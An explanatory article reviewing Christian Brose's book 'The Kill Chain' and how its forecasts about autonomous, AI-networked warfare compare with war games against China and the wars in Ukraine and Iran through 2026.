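# Christian Brose's "The Kill Chain" (2020): its forecast of AI-driven warfare and how it has held up

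## What the book argues and what it predicts

*The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare* is a 2020 book by Christian Brose about how the United States buys weapons and how it would fare in a war with China. Brose argues that large numbers of cheap autonomous machines, linked by artificial intelligence (AI), will beat small numbers of costly crewed ones, and that Washington has been slow to act on this. The trade magazine Kirkus Reviews called the book "alarmist at points" but told policymakers to heed the alarm.

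Brose had worked in the institutions the book criticises. According to the U.S. Congress' *Witness Biographies*, he wrote speeches for two secretaries of state, Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice, and advised Senator John McCain from 2009 to 2014. From 2015 to 2018 he was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, and led work on four of the annual laws that authorise its spending. In 2018 he moved to Anduril Industries, a start-up that builds autonomous systems, meaning machines that carry out delegated tasks without step-by-step human steering. He was its head of strategy when the book came out in April 2020, and had become its president by the time he appeared on ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not*. He was therefore recommending the kind of equipment his employer sells. PopMatters' review *'The Kill Chain'* says he "is not a neutral observer". His forecasts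 may still be right, but his job is a good reason to check them against evidence from elsewhere.

### The kill chain

The book's title is a military term. Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon chief financial officer, quotes Brose's definition in *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III*, published in The National Interest. A kill chain starts with "gaining understanding about what is happening", moves to a decision about what to do, and ends with an action that achieves an objective. The action need not kill anyone, so jamming a radar completes a kill chain just as sinking a ship does.

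Others divide the sequence differently. In *【文献紹介】Christian Brose, The Kill Chain*, Sakata (坂田), a Japanese air force officer, points to a six-step version from the US Congressional Budget Office that runs from identifying a target to assessing the damage. Officers also talk about the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Bradford (2021), who wrote up a talk Brose gave at the research organisation CNA, notes that both ideas were already familiar to defence practitioners.

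A platform is a single large military system, such as a fighter jet or an aircraft carrier. A battle network is the sensors, weapons and communications that together carry out kill chains. A fighter jet can carry out a whole kill chain alone, since its radar finds the enemy, its pilot decides what to do and its missile hits. But losing the jet means losing all three steps. Brose wants to spread the steps over many machines, and the publisher's summary of Brose (2020), *The kill chain*, describes the goal as "buying faster, better kill chains" instead of better versions of old systems.

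An example with invented numbers shows where the time goes. A coastal missile battery is hunting an enemy ship. Analysts need 45 minutes to find the ship in satellite and drone images, an officer needs 10 minutes to decide whether to fire, and the missile flies for 5 minutes. Using software to search the images would cut the first step to 1 minute.

| Invented case (all times in minutes) | Understand | Decide | Act | Total |
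|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts search; one ship | 45 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Software searches; one ship | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Software searches; twenty ships, officer judges each in turn | 1 | 200 | 5 | 206 for the last ship |
| Software searches; twenty ships, officer approves one rule for all | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 |

The officer takes 10 minutes to approve a strike, which is a sixth of the hour the process takes when analysts search for the ship, but most of the 16 minutes it takes when software does. Even a perfect sensor could then save only one more minute. When the software finds twenty ships at once, the last strike waits so long for approval that it takes longer than a strike on a single ship did under the old method. More officers would help, but it is cheaper to have an officer approve a rule once, such as striking any warship of a certain class inside a certain area tonight, and let machines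 apply it to each ship.

Before the book appeared, commanders had noticed that a faster fight brings more events at once than people can follow, which may push them to rely on AI (Breaking Defense, 2019). Brose told the CNA audience that new technology would matter more for sensing and deciding than for firing.

### Why Washington fell behind, in Brose's account

The book begins its history in 1993, when Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, predicted that networks of sensors and long-range precision weapons would shorten the kill chain and leave many traditional forces exposed. Few people in Washington disagreed. At Brookings' *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020), Brose said he had been shocked by how consistently officials had repeated the same ideas for 25 or 30 years without acting on them. He blames incentives for leading people who understood the problem to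 keep buying the wrong things.

They bought better platforms. In a review titled *The Kill Chain*, the retired Marine officer T. X. Hammes (2021) highlights Brose's complaint that the large budget increases early in the first Trump administration went mostly to new versions of old weapons. The neglect was clearest in computing. Nvidia sold a processor for self-driving cars that could perform 320 trillion operations a second. By Brose's count, that was 800 times what the computer aboard the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most advanced aircraft, could manage. Most other weapons could not interpret their own data at all, so people did it later, somewhere else.

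Meanwhile, mergers reduced the number of defence firms from 107 to 5, according to the book's figures, cited in American University's *Book Review*. Procedures grew more burdensome as competition declined, and the Pentagon once spent two years and $17 million on testing a pistol. In another review, titled *The Kill Chain*, army strategist Daniel Sukman (2021) repeats the book's charge that the surviving firms spend more on complying with regulations than on research.

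Commercial technology firms then overtook them. According to the book, the top five US defence companies invested $6.2 billion in research in 2018, while the top five commercial companies invested $70.5 billion, more than eleven times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because government contracts fund much weapons research and are not counted in the firms' own investment, and a good part of the commercial money went on phones and advertising. But the commercial money also paid for machine learning and cheap sensors, which a fast kill chain needs, and the Pentagon had made itself an unattractive customer for these firms.

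Brose argues that China used the same years well. In Brose (2020), *Testimony of Christian Brose*, he told a House task force that America had built its military on assumptions "that are being overturned": that its forward bases are safe, that its satellites can't be attacked, and that it will have time to build up its forces before a war. The book's first evidence is a series of war games that the United States almost always lost. Brose wants the United States to give up on military dominance in Asia and settle for denying it to China. He would set aside about 5 per cent of the defence budget, nearly $40 billion, and hold annual contests for old and new companies to solve a stated military problem, with guaranteed money for the winner.

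Reviewers mostly accepted Brose's diagnosis but criticized his remedy. Sukman objects that Brose asks for more drones and more AI without a tested operational concept for fighting with them. Mitchell White, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, says the book doesn't connect the problem to the solution, and notes that stationing large new forces and even factories in Asia closely resembles the expeditionary warfare Brose wants to leave behind. Hammes complains that Brose has no plan for changing the incentives of Congress, but the book does offer one: talk to members early, encourage firms to lobby for new systems, and base those systems in the districts that would lose the old ones. White's point is harder to dismiss, because cheap, short-range drones would still need a way to reach the Taiwan Strait.

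### Eight forecasts

Brose had published seven of the eight claims here a year before the book, in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay he adapted from an August 2018 paper. Majalla's reprint has the full text. The eighth claim, about a single person commanding many machines, comes from the book and from a May 2020 discussion at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

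1. Small fleets of large, costly, crewed systems "will not survive on future battlefields". Heavy losses of warships or crewed jets to cheaper weapons would support this. Long operations within an enemy's missile range, with few losses, would count against it.
2. Hiding becomes far more difficult, and stealth technology "is living on borrowed time", because cheap satellites and commercial sensors will watch everything. Stealth aircraft that still get past modern air defences are evidence to the contrary.
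3. Mass, meaning military strength that comes from numbers, returns through expendable systems, machines cheap enough that losing many of them is acceptable. In place of one destroyer, the near future "could see dozens of autonomous vessels". The things to look at are how many such machines countries build and whether they settle battles or merely add to them.
4. Communications that run through a central hub "will not survive", and each machine will process its own data. Forces that go on fighting through central command posts while under attack would tell against this.
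5. One person will command many machines, where today many people stand behind each one. The ratio of operators to machines is the measure.
6. Intelligent systems will "radically reduce the time" between identifying a target and attacking it. Anyone with access to the records can time this.
7. The United States could lose its place as the leading military power, "not in the distant future but very soon".
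8. If the American transition fails, it will "likely fail for reasons other than the ethical opposition" of campaigners against killer robots. Brose expects the obstacles to be officials, pilots, contractors and members of Congress with something to lose.

None of the eight forecasts has a date or a numerical probability. The closest Brose comes is "very soon" for the loss of primacy and "unsettlingly high" for the odds that reform fails. The forecasts therefore can't be graded with the Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. It takes the probability a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, and lower is better. Calculating it requires both a probability and a deadline for deciding whether the event happened. Without a deadline,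 a carrier fleet that is still afloat in 2030 would not prove Brose wrong, because the forecast could still come true later. The claim about primacy is even harder to test, because Brose says only that the loss could happen. Readers can still assess whether events since 2020 have moved towards or away from each forecast, and how fast.

Brose also softened the claims in conversation. At Brookings he said that the United States would need aircraft carriers "for many years to come" and that an old bomber used in a new way would be the right answer to some problems. At Hudson he conceded that the best battle network might consist entirely of existing systems. He seems to have expected costly platforms to fail close to a well-armed opponent such as China, but to stay useful farther away or against weaker enemies. Taken literally, though, his remarks would retract most of the first forecast.

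The forecasts also depend on one another. Brose expects cheap sensors to end hiding, which leaves large platforms exposed to attack and gives victory to the side with more machines. Those machines need autonomy because people cannot steer so many by hand. Much of this depends on the claim about hiding. If stealth, decoys and jamming keep working, expensive platforms will survive longer and the case for mass will weaken. The forecast about speed is mostly independent of the others. AI could also shorten the kill chains of carriers and crewed bombers, which would strengthen the old force and help it last.

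### Who or what decides

People use "AI-decided warfare" to mean either that AI determines who wins or that AI decides whom to kill. Brose forecast that AI would determine who wins. In the 2019 essay, he wrote that future militaries will stand out for "the quality of their software, especially their artificial intelligence".

Brose argued for keeping people in charge of killing. American University's reviewer reports that he calls the use of killer robots "neither expected nor wanted". In his abstract for a talk at MIT, *Technological Disruption and the Future of War*, Brose (2020) describes a battle network that helps people understand, decide and act quickly. He calls this arrangement "human command, machine control", meaning that people set goals and limits and machines carry out tasks within them. He credits the phrase to Bryan Clark, his host at Hudson, and Clark's colleague Dan Patt.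 In the record of that discussion, Clark (2020), *Transcript*, Brose rejects the Pentagon's usual term, manned-unmanned teaming, because it puts the person and the machine on an equal footing. He sees autonomy as a relationship, long familiar to armies, in which a superior hands tasks to a subordinate.

This still gives machines a part in the killing. Hammes reads the book as "adamant that success will require autonomous weapons", which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. In his 2019 essay, Brose calls for systems to be autonomous "to the extent that is ethically acceptable" and suggests borrowing the legal idea of an "area of active hostilities", a limited zone in which the threshold for using force is lower. In the invented case of the twenty ships, the officer approves a rule, and the software then picks the targets by working out which radar echoes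 are warships and which are ferries. Brose's position excludes machines that set their own goals, but it leaves room for a machine to choose the particular ship or person to attack.

Brose thought this would be good for the ethics of war, because people with less menial work would have more attention left for moral questions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a DKI APCSS chapter on command responsibility, warns that layers of computation and confidence scores can instead give leaders "moral insulation", so that a killing feels authorised by procedure and nobody feels fully responsible for it. The outcome depends on what commanders do with the time they save. The invented example supports the chapter's warning, because the officer delegated in the first place for lack of time to think about each ship.

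### Can testing make a machine trustworthy?

Brose argued at Hudson that armies already know how to build the trust a commander needs to delegate. They train soldiers, test them, and give them responsibility as they prove themselves, and he saw no reason to judge machines differently. The book doesn't demand perfection from autonomous weapons. As Hammes sums up its standard, they have to decide better than humans do under the stress of combat. Brose wrote in 2019 that an intelligent machine will probably tell a tank from another vehicle more reliably than a frightened 19-year-old can.

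Passing a test proves less about an AI system than about a recruit. A recruit has two decades of ordinary life to draw on, so nobody needs to check separately that they can recognise a surrendering soldier in snow as well as in sunshine. An image classifier trained on summer footage may have learned nothing about snow, and its designers may not discover this until winter. Breaking Defense reported that the former director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have AI analyse drone video, admitted that its early versions were right little more than half the time. Newer models have far more general knowledge, which narrows the gap with recruits, but C2COE's *Human Oversight in AI drive defence* (2025) notes that even developers struggle to explain how complex models reach a decision.

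If a system gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided that the trials resemble the conditions of use. In war, the enemy works hard to create conditions that differ from the trials. A thousand drones with the same software can also all fall for the same decoy at once, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. If one person commands all thousand drones, as Brose predicts, that person is unlikely to catch the error in time.

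Johnson argues that AI cannot reliably or safely complement human judgement, let alone replace it, in grasping the strategic situation that commanders face, but Brose would leave most of that judgement to people anyway. The real disagreement is over intermediate tasks, such as deciding whether an approaching boat is hostile. A machine may well do this better than a tired sailor in familiar waters and much worse in unfamiliar ones. Brose's standard of comparing machines with people is sensible for such tasks, but applying it requires knowing the machine's error rate in the conditions of the actual war, which testing on a range cannot fully establish.

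So trust has to be limited to the task, place and opponent the testers had in mind, and they have to earn it again each time the opponent changes tactics. That takes time, but Brose wrote in 2019 that the greater danger was that Americans would "move too slowly and not be trusting enough". Sukman cites the Army's Future Combat Systems programme as a warning about fielding new equipment before it is ready, and Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* similarly argues that the pursuit of speed creates brittleness and undermines trust. Brose's yearly contests could meet part of the objection if the judges brought in a team to fool the machines and marked entrants down for every decoy they hit.

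## War games and force comparisons: is the United States losing its edge to China?

In the best-known sentence of *The Kill Chain*, Brose wrote that "we have lost almost every single time" in a decade of war games against China, simulations in which teams play the two sides of a conflict. In a passage reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog*, he added that the Pentagon knew this well but most members of Congress did not. These losses are the book's strongest support for its forecast that the United States could "very soon" lose its place as the leading military power.

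### Where the claim comes from

Few people outside the government can check this claim. *Great Military Rivalry* (2021), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that most of these games are secret, especially the most important ones, and that the public learns about them from former officials. The study quotes three: Brose, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, and David Ochmanek, an analyst at the research organisation RAND who had planned forces at the Pentagon under President Obama.

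These accounts may not be independent. According to PopMatters, Brose cites a 2018 briefing at which an Obama-era official told senators that "Blue gets its ass handed to it", blue being the American team. Ochmanek used the same words in public in March 2019, so he was probably the official. Mitchell White's review in The Strategy Bridge traces Brose's alarm to a series of 2017 war games that the United States lost to Russia as well as China.

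In RAND's *A New Approach for the U.S. Armed Forces* (2024), Ochmanek recalls Pacific Vision, a 2008 war game in which RAND's experts played China and Air Force staff played the United States. In less than 24 hours, 100 American aircraft were burning on the ground at Guam. Walker (2014) reports that analysts in the same exercise assumed every missile from American F-22 fighters would hit and every Chinese missile would miss, and the United States still lost the air battle because the F-22s ran out of missiles.

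The people running such games can bias the results in either direction. Work recalled that when the Chinese side wrecked American command networks, the organisers would stop the game, restart it and ask that side not to "be so bad", which makes the United States look stronger than it is. A sceptical writer on the USNI Blog found it suspicious that Ochmanek's account of the defeats came with a remedy costing $24 billion a year. The writer argued that games should be used to test plans, not to sell them. Readers can fairly raise the same complaint about Brose, whose employer makes part of the remedy he recommends.

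Brose imagines the war opening much as it does in these games. Most of the American ships, aircraft and munitions are thousands of miles away when it starts. China blinds satellites with lasers, jams them or shoots them down. Its missiles destroy American fighters before their pilots can take off, and American aircraft carriers have to retreat out of range. Reinforcements come under attack all the way across the Pacific. Brose thought the United States could lose Taiwan in hours or days, though it planned to spend weeks moving forces into position. Ochmanek similarly notes that the United States took five months to assemble the forces that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, while a war over Taiwan might allow five days.

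### The games anyone can read

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, designed a war game so that outsiders could examine its methods. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes how players from government, think tanks and the military played out a 2026 Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Each turn covered three and a half days. Dice, tables and computer programs settled the combat under fixed rules, some based on weapons data and others on past landings such as Normandy and Okinawa. The team ran the scenario it considered most likely three times, then varied the assumptions.

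In most runs the invasion failed. Chinese troops always got ashore, but American submarines, bombers and fighters sank their supply ships before the troops could capture a port or airfield and keep it working. Even when it won, the American side lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* gives losses of 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops for the most likely scenario.

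Much of the disagreement between the CSIS games and the secret ones seems to be about how fast China can land soldiers. In the RAND games Ochmanek describes, China puts 100,000 people on Taiwan while the United States spends days failing to suppress Chinese air defences. CSIS allowed China about 8,000 on the first day and 16,000 in three and a half days. At that rate, landing 100,000 would take about three weeks, even if China lost no ships. The faster the landing, the less time submarines and bombers have to attack the fleet, and a fast one may be over before they can stop it.

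CSIS suspects that landings happen too quickly in secret games because the designers have rich data on the chance that a given weapon destroys a given target, and rely on it more than on the history of amphibious war. It gives other possible reasons too: many of the games cover only the first few days, before American reinforcements arrive, and panels of experts often decide the outcomes by judgement. Designers may also assume that China's forces will perform as well as their equipment allows, which is prudent but can mislead. Before the 1991 Gulf War, models built on the same assumption about Iraq's army overstated American casualties by several orders of magnitude. CSIS admits that these are informed guesses. It could not tell whether the press accounts of American defeats described different games or repeated the same few reports.

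In April 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, ran a war game set in 2027 for the House of Representatives' committee on China. The members of Congress advised an imaginary president, and two CNAS experts played Beijing. *Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023) reports that neither side had won after six days of fighting. China had landed around 50,000 troops and lost more than 40,000, along with over 100 surface ships. The United States had lost over 90 aircraft and two submarines. The report describes this as a relatively good result for the American side, and it depended on munitions and base defences that the designers assumed the Pentagon would have bought by 2027.

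These results support some of Brose's forecasts and count against others. In the CSIS games, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large surface warships, and 90 per cent of the aircraft losses happened on the ground. That fits his warning about large, expensive, crewed systems. But submarines and bombers, which are also large, expensive and crewed, did the most to stop the invasion. Stealth aircraft also did well once they were in the air. Business Insider quotes Work as saying that in every game he knew of, the F-35 "rules the sky when it's in the sky" but is destroyed in large numbers on its airfield.

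A newer war game examined the mix of aircraft the Air Force should buy. Participants concluded that long-range kill chains, which depend on sensors and weapons in different places, are easier for an enemy to disrupt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. They favoured stealthy bombers and fighters that can carry out more of the kill chain themselves. Spreading the steps over many machines, as Brose wants, works only if the machines can still locate and communicate with each other, or can operate without doing so.

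### Running out of missiles

The most consistent finding is that the United States runs out of missiles. In the CNAS game, American forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles in three days and would have used up their land-attack missiles within two weeks. Seth Jones reports in CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* (2026) that the United States ran out of some types of long-range missile within a week in several CSIS games. Taiwan ran out of anti-ship cruise missiles in about the same time. Work recalled that American forces looked good for five days and much worse after ten, which would fit this pattern.

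Defensive missiles may run out even sooner. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* estimates that the United States has less than 10 per cent of the interceptors it would need for a long war with China, and would use them up within days if China fired even a fraction of its missiles at American bases. The 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, has since reduced the stocks further. Contractors need at least three years to replace the Tomahawks and the Patriot and THAAD interceptors, according to a CSIS analysis in PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*. Some American defence officials deny any shortage, and the exact inventories are secret. But missiles have run short in war games with different players and rules since 2008, which makes this problem more believable than any one game's prediction of who would win.

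### Why losing a game is not a forecast

A war game can show which bases are exposed or which missile runs out first, but it cannot give the probability of winning, because the designers choose the conditions. Suppose the defence of Taiwan succeeds whenever Japan lets American aircraft fight from its bases and fails whenever Japan refuses. A team that has Japan refuse in 5 of 20 games will report that the United States lost 25% of the games, and a team that has Japan refuse in 15 will report 75%, but neither figure measures how likely Japan is to refuse.

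Game designers looking for weaknesses have good reason to close the bases often, since an easy victory teaches them little. A long run of defeats may therefore mean that they were thorough. Ochmanek, whose aim was to find vulnerabilities, has said in a remark CSIS quotes that even the games America loses don't necessarily reflect how a real war would go. The CSIS victories call for the same caution, because their share of the 24 runs also depends on which scenarios the team picked. The CNAS game calls for even more, because it was played only once.

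China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading. CSIS's *Lights Out?* describes 26 war games of a blockade, which suggested that it would be expensive and risky for Beijing and could grow into a large war. Brose's sentence is probably a fair report of what Pentagon insiders saw, but it is much weaker evidence of how a war would go than it seems.

### Where China leads

Counts of forces and factories avoid some of these problems, and most have moved in the direction Brose predicted. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 called China's build-up "historic" and said the United States was increasingly vulnerable (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon did (CBS News, *China's military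 equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*).

Cheap labour helps explain how China does this with a smaller budget. The Belfer Center calculated in 2021 that the Pentagon spent over $100,000 a year on each active service member, while China spent about $28,000 on each of its roughly two million. At American rates, its forces would cost at least $146 billion more a year, nearly as much as China's estimated spending on equipment. But one year of purchases doesn't offset the ships and aircraft the United States has accumulated over decades.

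China's clearest lead is in land-based missiles. In 2021 it had more than 1,250 with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, by the Belfer Center's count. The United States had only one type of conventional land-based ballistic missile, with a range of at most 300 kilometres, though it could also fire missiles from ships, submarines and aircraft. John Culver, one of three experts in Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (July 2026), says China can now hit every American base from Okinawa to beyond Guam, and that almost none of them are protected against precision attack.

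The three agree that the United States leads under the sea, but they disagree about the overall balance. Michael O'Hanlon thinks China is "not even close to parity", and lists aircraft carriers, long-distance supply and combat experience among the American strengths. Bruce Jones thinks China would probably have the upper hand near its own coast, or could at least make fighting there too damaging for the United States. They can both be right, because the United States can send a large force almost anywhere in the world, which China can't, while China has the advantage around Taiwan, close to its own airfields and factories. Brose's forecast has not come true if it refers to global reach, but the United States may already have lost its lead if it refers to the ability to win a war near China with tolerable losses.

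The undersea lead may also shrink. Culver notes that ageing Los Angeles-class boats make up almost half of the American fleet of about 50 attack submarines. American shipyards deliver 1.2 new ones a year against a target of two, according to Seth Jones. China has opened three large submarine yards. But there is corruption in China's arms industry, and the country has dismissed at least 53 per cent of its most senior officers since 2024. Its forces have not fought a war in decades, so nobody knows how well they would perform.

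Brose expected the quality of software to set future militaries apart, but most of the recent alarm is about manufacturing capacity. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) attributes the shrinking margin of deterrence to American and allied industry's inability to produce and sustain advanced weapons in quantity, not to a failure to invent them. China is the world's dominant maker of commercial drones. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the United States lacks both the weapons it would need against China and the capacity to build enough of them, and that cheap drones and missiles are the only realistic way to close the gap within two years. This supports Brose's case for fielding weapons in large numbers, though a country can have excellent AI and still lack the machines to use it in.

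### Defense without dominance

Brose calls his plan to deny China control of Asia "defense without dominance". The United States would adopt the methods China uses to keep American forces away from its coast. An invader has to cross the water, land and keep supplies coming for weeks, while a defender only has to stop one of these steps. In the CSIS games, the United States never controlled the sea or air around Taiwan and could not get significant forces onto the island, but it usually sank enough ships to defeat the invasion. The games are therefore some of the best evidence for Brose's strategy, though they are also the best public evidence against his most famous sentence.

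White objected that stationing large forces and factories in Asia looks like the old expeditionary warfare, and also asks how Brose would protect them. White argues that defending fixed sites would require control of the surrounding land, air and computer networks, which is the dominance Brose says America can do without. The book has no chapter on how to defend such sites.

Brose's best answer is that much of the new force would not need protecting. If systems are cheap to build and replace, he writes, "we would be more willing and able to lose them". In Ochmanek's version, American forces would send large numbers of cheap drones over the strait to find targets, lose hundreds, and keep sending more, because the missiles China would use to shoot them down cost more than the drones. He would protect the bases with concrete shelters and quick runway repairs, which don't require control of the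 sky. In the CNAS game, dispersed forces with good base defences mostly survived the first strikes, but Seth Jones finds that real American bases in the Pacific still lack enough hardened shelters, fuel stores and munitions bunkers.

That solves the problem for the drones better than for the factories. A factory in Japan would be within range of Chinese missiles, and its owners could not treat it as expendable. A factory in Taiwan would soon run short of imported parts, since no cargo ship got through in the CSIS games once the fighting began. Building the drones in peacetime and storing them in many places on the island would be safer, but Culver points out that many of the short-range models that have done well in Ukraine would be useless until Chinese troops had landed. Longer-range drones could fly from Japan or the Philippines if those governments agreed. Bombers can attack from Australia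 or Alaska without any of these arrangements, which is a good reason to keep buying them and the missiles they carry, even though Brose expected crewed aircraft to fare badly.

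## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show

The wars in Ukraine and Iran can settle some questions that the war games leave open. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than two years after Brose's book came out, and the two armies were still fighting in November 2026. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in Operation Epic Fury at the end of February 2026. Neither war has neutral records. Ukraine's government has reasons to report large Russian losses, and Brose, who discussed both wars at length in 2026, is president of a company that sells weapons for them.

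### How much of the killing drones do

Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives monthly figures between 26,000 and 34,000. The ministry says that units filmed every strike and that Brave1, a defence innovation body, checked the footage.

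That count leaves out casualties from other weapons, but it can be used to estimate a rough minimum for the drones' share in October. Drones caused 27,829 casualties in the first 25 days, about 1,113 a day, or roughly 34,500 for the month at the same pace. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses from all causes at 68,104 in November, above the previous record, set in October, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026). October's total must therefore have been lower than 68,104, so drones accounted for at least half of it. This estimate assumes that the ministry and the General Staff count casualties in the same way, and the ministry may count a soldier twice if drones hit him twice.

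The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has given a much higher figure, over 95 per cent, but *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports it as a share of strikes, some of which may miss. Russian tactics also explain some of the losses. In *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026), a Ukrainian corps says that Russian commanders receive deadlines for taking ground and then cannot call off a failing attack. Such attacks would also lead to heavy losses against artillery.

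Killing on this scale uses up many drones. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites a British estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. President Zelenskyy then set a target of a million new ones for 2024, or about 83,000 a month. These figures are old by the standards of this war, but Ukraine was already treating drones more like ammunition than like aircraft.

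### Who is flying them

Most of the drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. In a May 2026 New York Times interview, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Douthat (2026) asked Brose whether drones there were already killing people with no human involved. Brose said he didn't know everything happening there, but he did not see "a large amount of automation yet on the battlefield". He described skilled pilots steering drones into soldiers and vehicles. His company would gain if buyers believed the opposite, which makes his account easier to trust.

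Software has taken over parts of the flight, mainly because of jamming. Pilots usually steer by video sent over radio, and jammers tend to break that link near the target, where the enemy has placed them. With machine guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Automatic target recognition software picks out what looks like a tank or a person. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves. McAuliffe says a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", but thinks one with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course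 of the Ukraine war* that Zelenskyy has warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

Drones can avoid jamming without AI. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. Fog is harder to overcome. On 12 November 2026 Ukraine's drone forces counted 688 hits on Russian troops. The next day the Russians attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, and the count fell to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. That is a drop of 36 per cent on a day when more targets were presumably in the open. It was only one day, but more autonomy would not obviously have helped, since the software relies on the same camera as the pilot.

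Brose predicted that one person would control many drones at once. High output per person does not by itself show this, because a pilot can reach a high daily total by flying one drone after another. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's specialist drone branch, hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November by their own count, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем* puts the branch's share at 35 per cent of all hits on enemy targets and 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel. That is 21 times as many hits per person as in the rest of the armed forces, though the rest includes support staff. Brose's own example of such control is a fighter pilot leading three to five robotic aircraft, which his company was only starting to manufacture in April 2026.

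### What did the damage in Iran

Brose told the historian Roberts (2026) in April that Epic Fury looked to him much more like "shock and awe", the American bombing of Iraq in 2003, than the preview of AI warfare that some people saw in it. By his account, the United States and Israel did enormous damage to Iran's leadership, armed forces and arms industry, much of it with costly missiles and crewed aircraft. The aircraft included long-range bombers, and he cited press reports that colonels were flying them into Iran because of their experience.

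Iran shot down an F-15E fighter, which worried Brose but did not surprise him. Roberts also mentioned an American plane that Iran had hit on the ground, apparently with the help of Russian intelligence. Most aircraft losses in the CSIS war games also happened on the ground. According to Brose, enemies in the Middle East now shoot down American Predator and Reaper drones in very large numbers. The Reaper is large, slow and expensive, so removing the pilot is not enough to make an aircraft expendable. Roberts also noted that Britain had refused to let the Americans use its air bases for the first assault, and war-game designers have to guess whether Japan would do the same.

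*US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Brose told a Washington Post event in June that the United States "shot eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks". A week earlier he had told Douthat that it was "something like eight years' worth", and that he had read this in public reports. He is therefore not an independent source for the number, and his later figure was slightly higher. The number also depends on the production rate he assumes, since 800 missiles would be eight years' output at 100 a year but only four at 200. The CSIS estimate that contractors need at least three years to replace the Tomahawks also suggests that the United States used them much faster than it makes them, but it doesn't confirm his figure. Replacing eight to ten years' worth in three years would require factories to work at about three times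 their old rate.

The damage shows that expensive weapons work, but the United States had few cheaper ones to try, so we can't conclude that those would have failed. Brose explained at the June event that forces will fire Tomahawks if they have nothing else available.

Iran kept fighting. In late May, three months into the war, Brose said that it could still build and launch one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets, and that these and drone boats were keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed. He had told Roberts in April that the bombing had degraded Iran's forces, but that cheap weapons would let it rebuild them quickly. By then the Americans had copied one of Iran's Shahed drones and were firing the copies at Iran, which Brose called a victory for "Iranian innovation and American copying".

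Brose said less about whether AI chose the targets. He described the AI in weapons such as his company's robotic fighter as "pretty rudimentary" compared with the chatbots people use every day, because deciding what a weapon may do alone takes so much care. He did not explain in either interview how officers picked targets in Iran or who approved the strikes, so his account is not evidence either way about whether machines made those decisions.

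### A cheap drone and the missile that stops it

A defender must choose what to fire at Iran's drones. The example below uses invented but realistic prices and hit rates. The attacker pays $35,000 for each drone. The defender keeps shooting until the drone is down, so the average cost of stopping it is the price of one interceptor divided by the chance that it hits.

| Invented case | Price of one interceptor | Chance of a hit | Average cost of stopping one drone | Defender's cost for each attacker's dollar |
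|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large air-defence missile | $4,000,000 | 90% | $4,440,000 | $127 |
| Small interceptor drone | $15,000 | 50% | $30,000 | $0.86 |

A hundred drones cost the attacker $3.5 million. Defending against them costs $444 million with large missiles but only $3 million with small interceptors, even though the small interceptors miss half the time.

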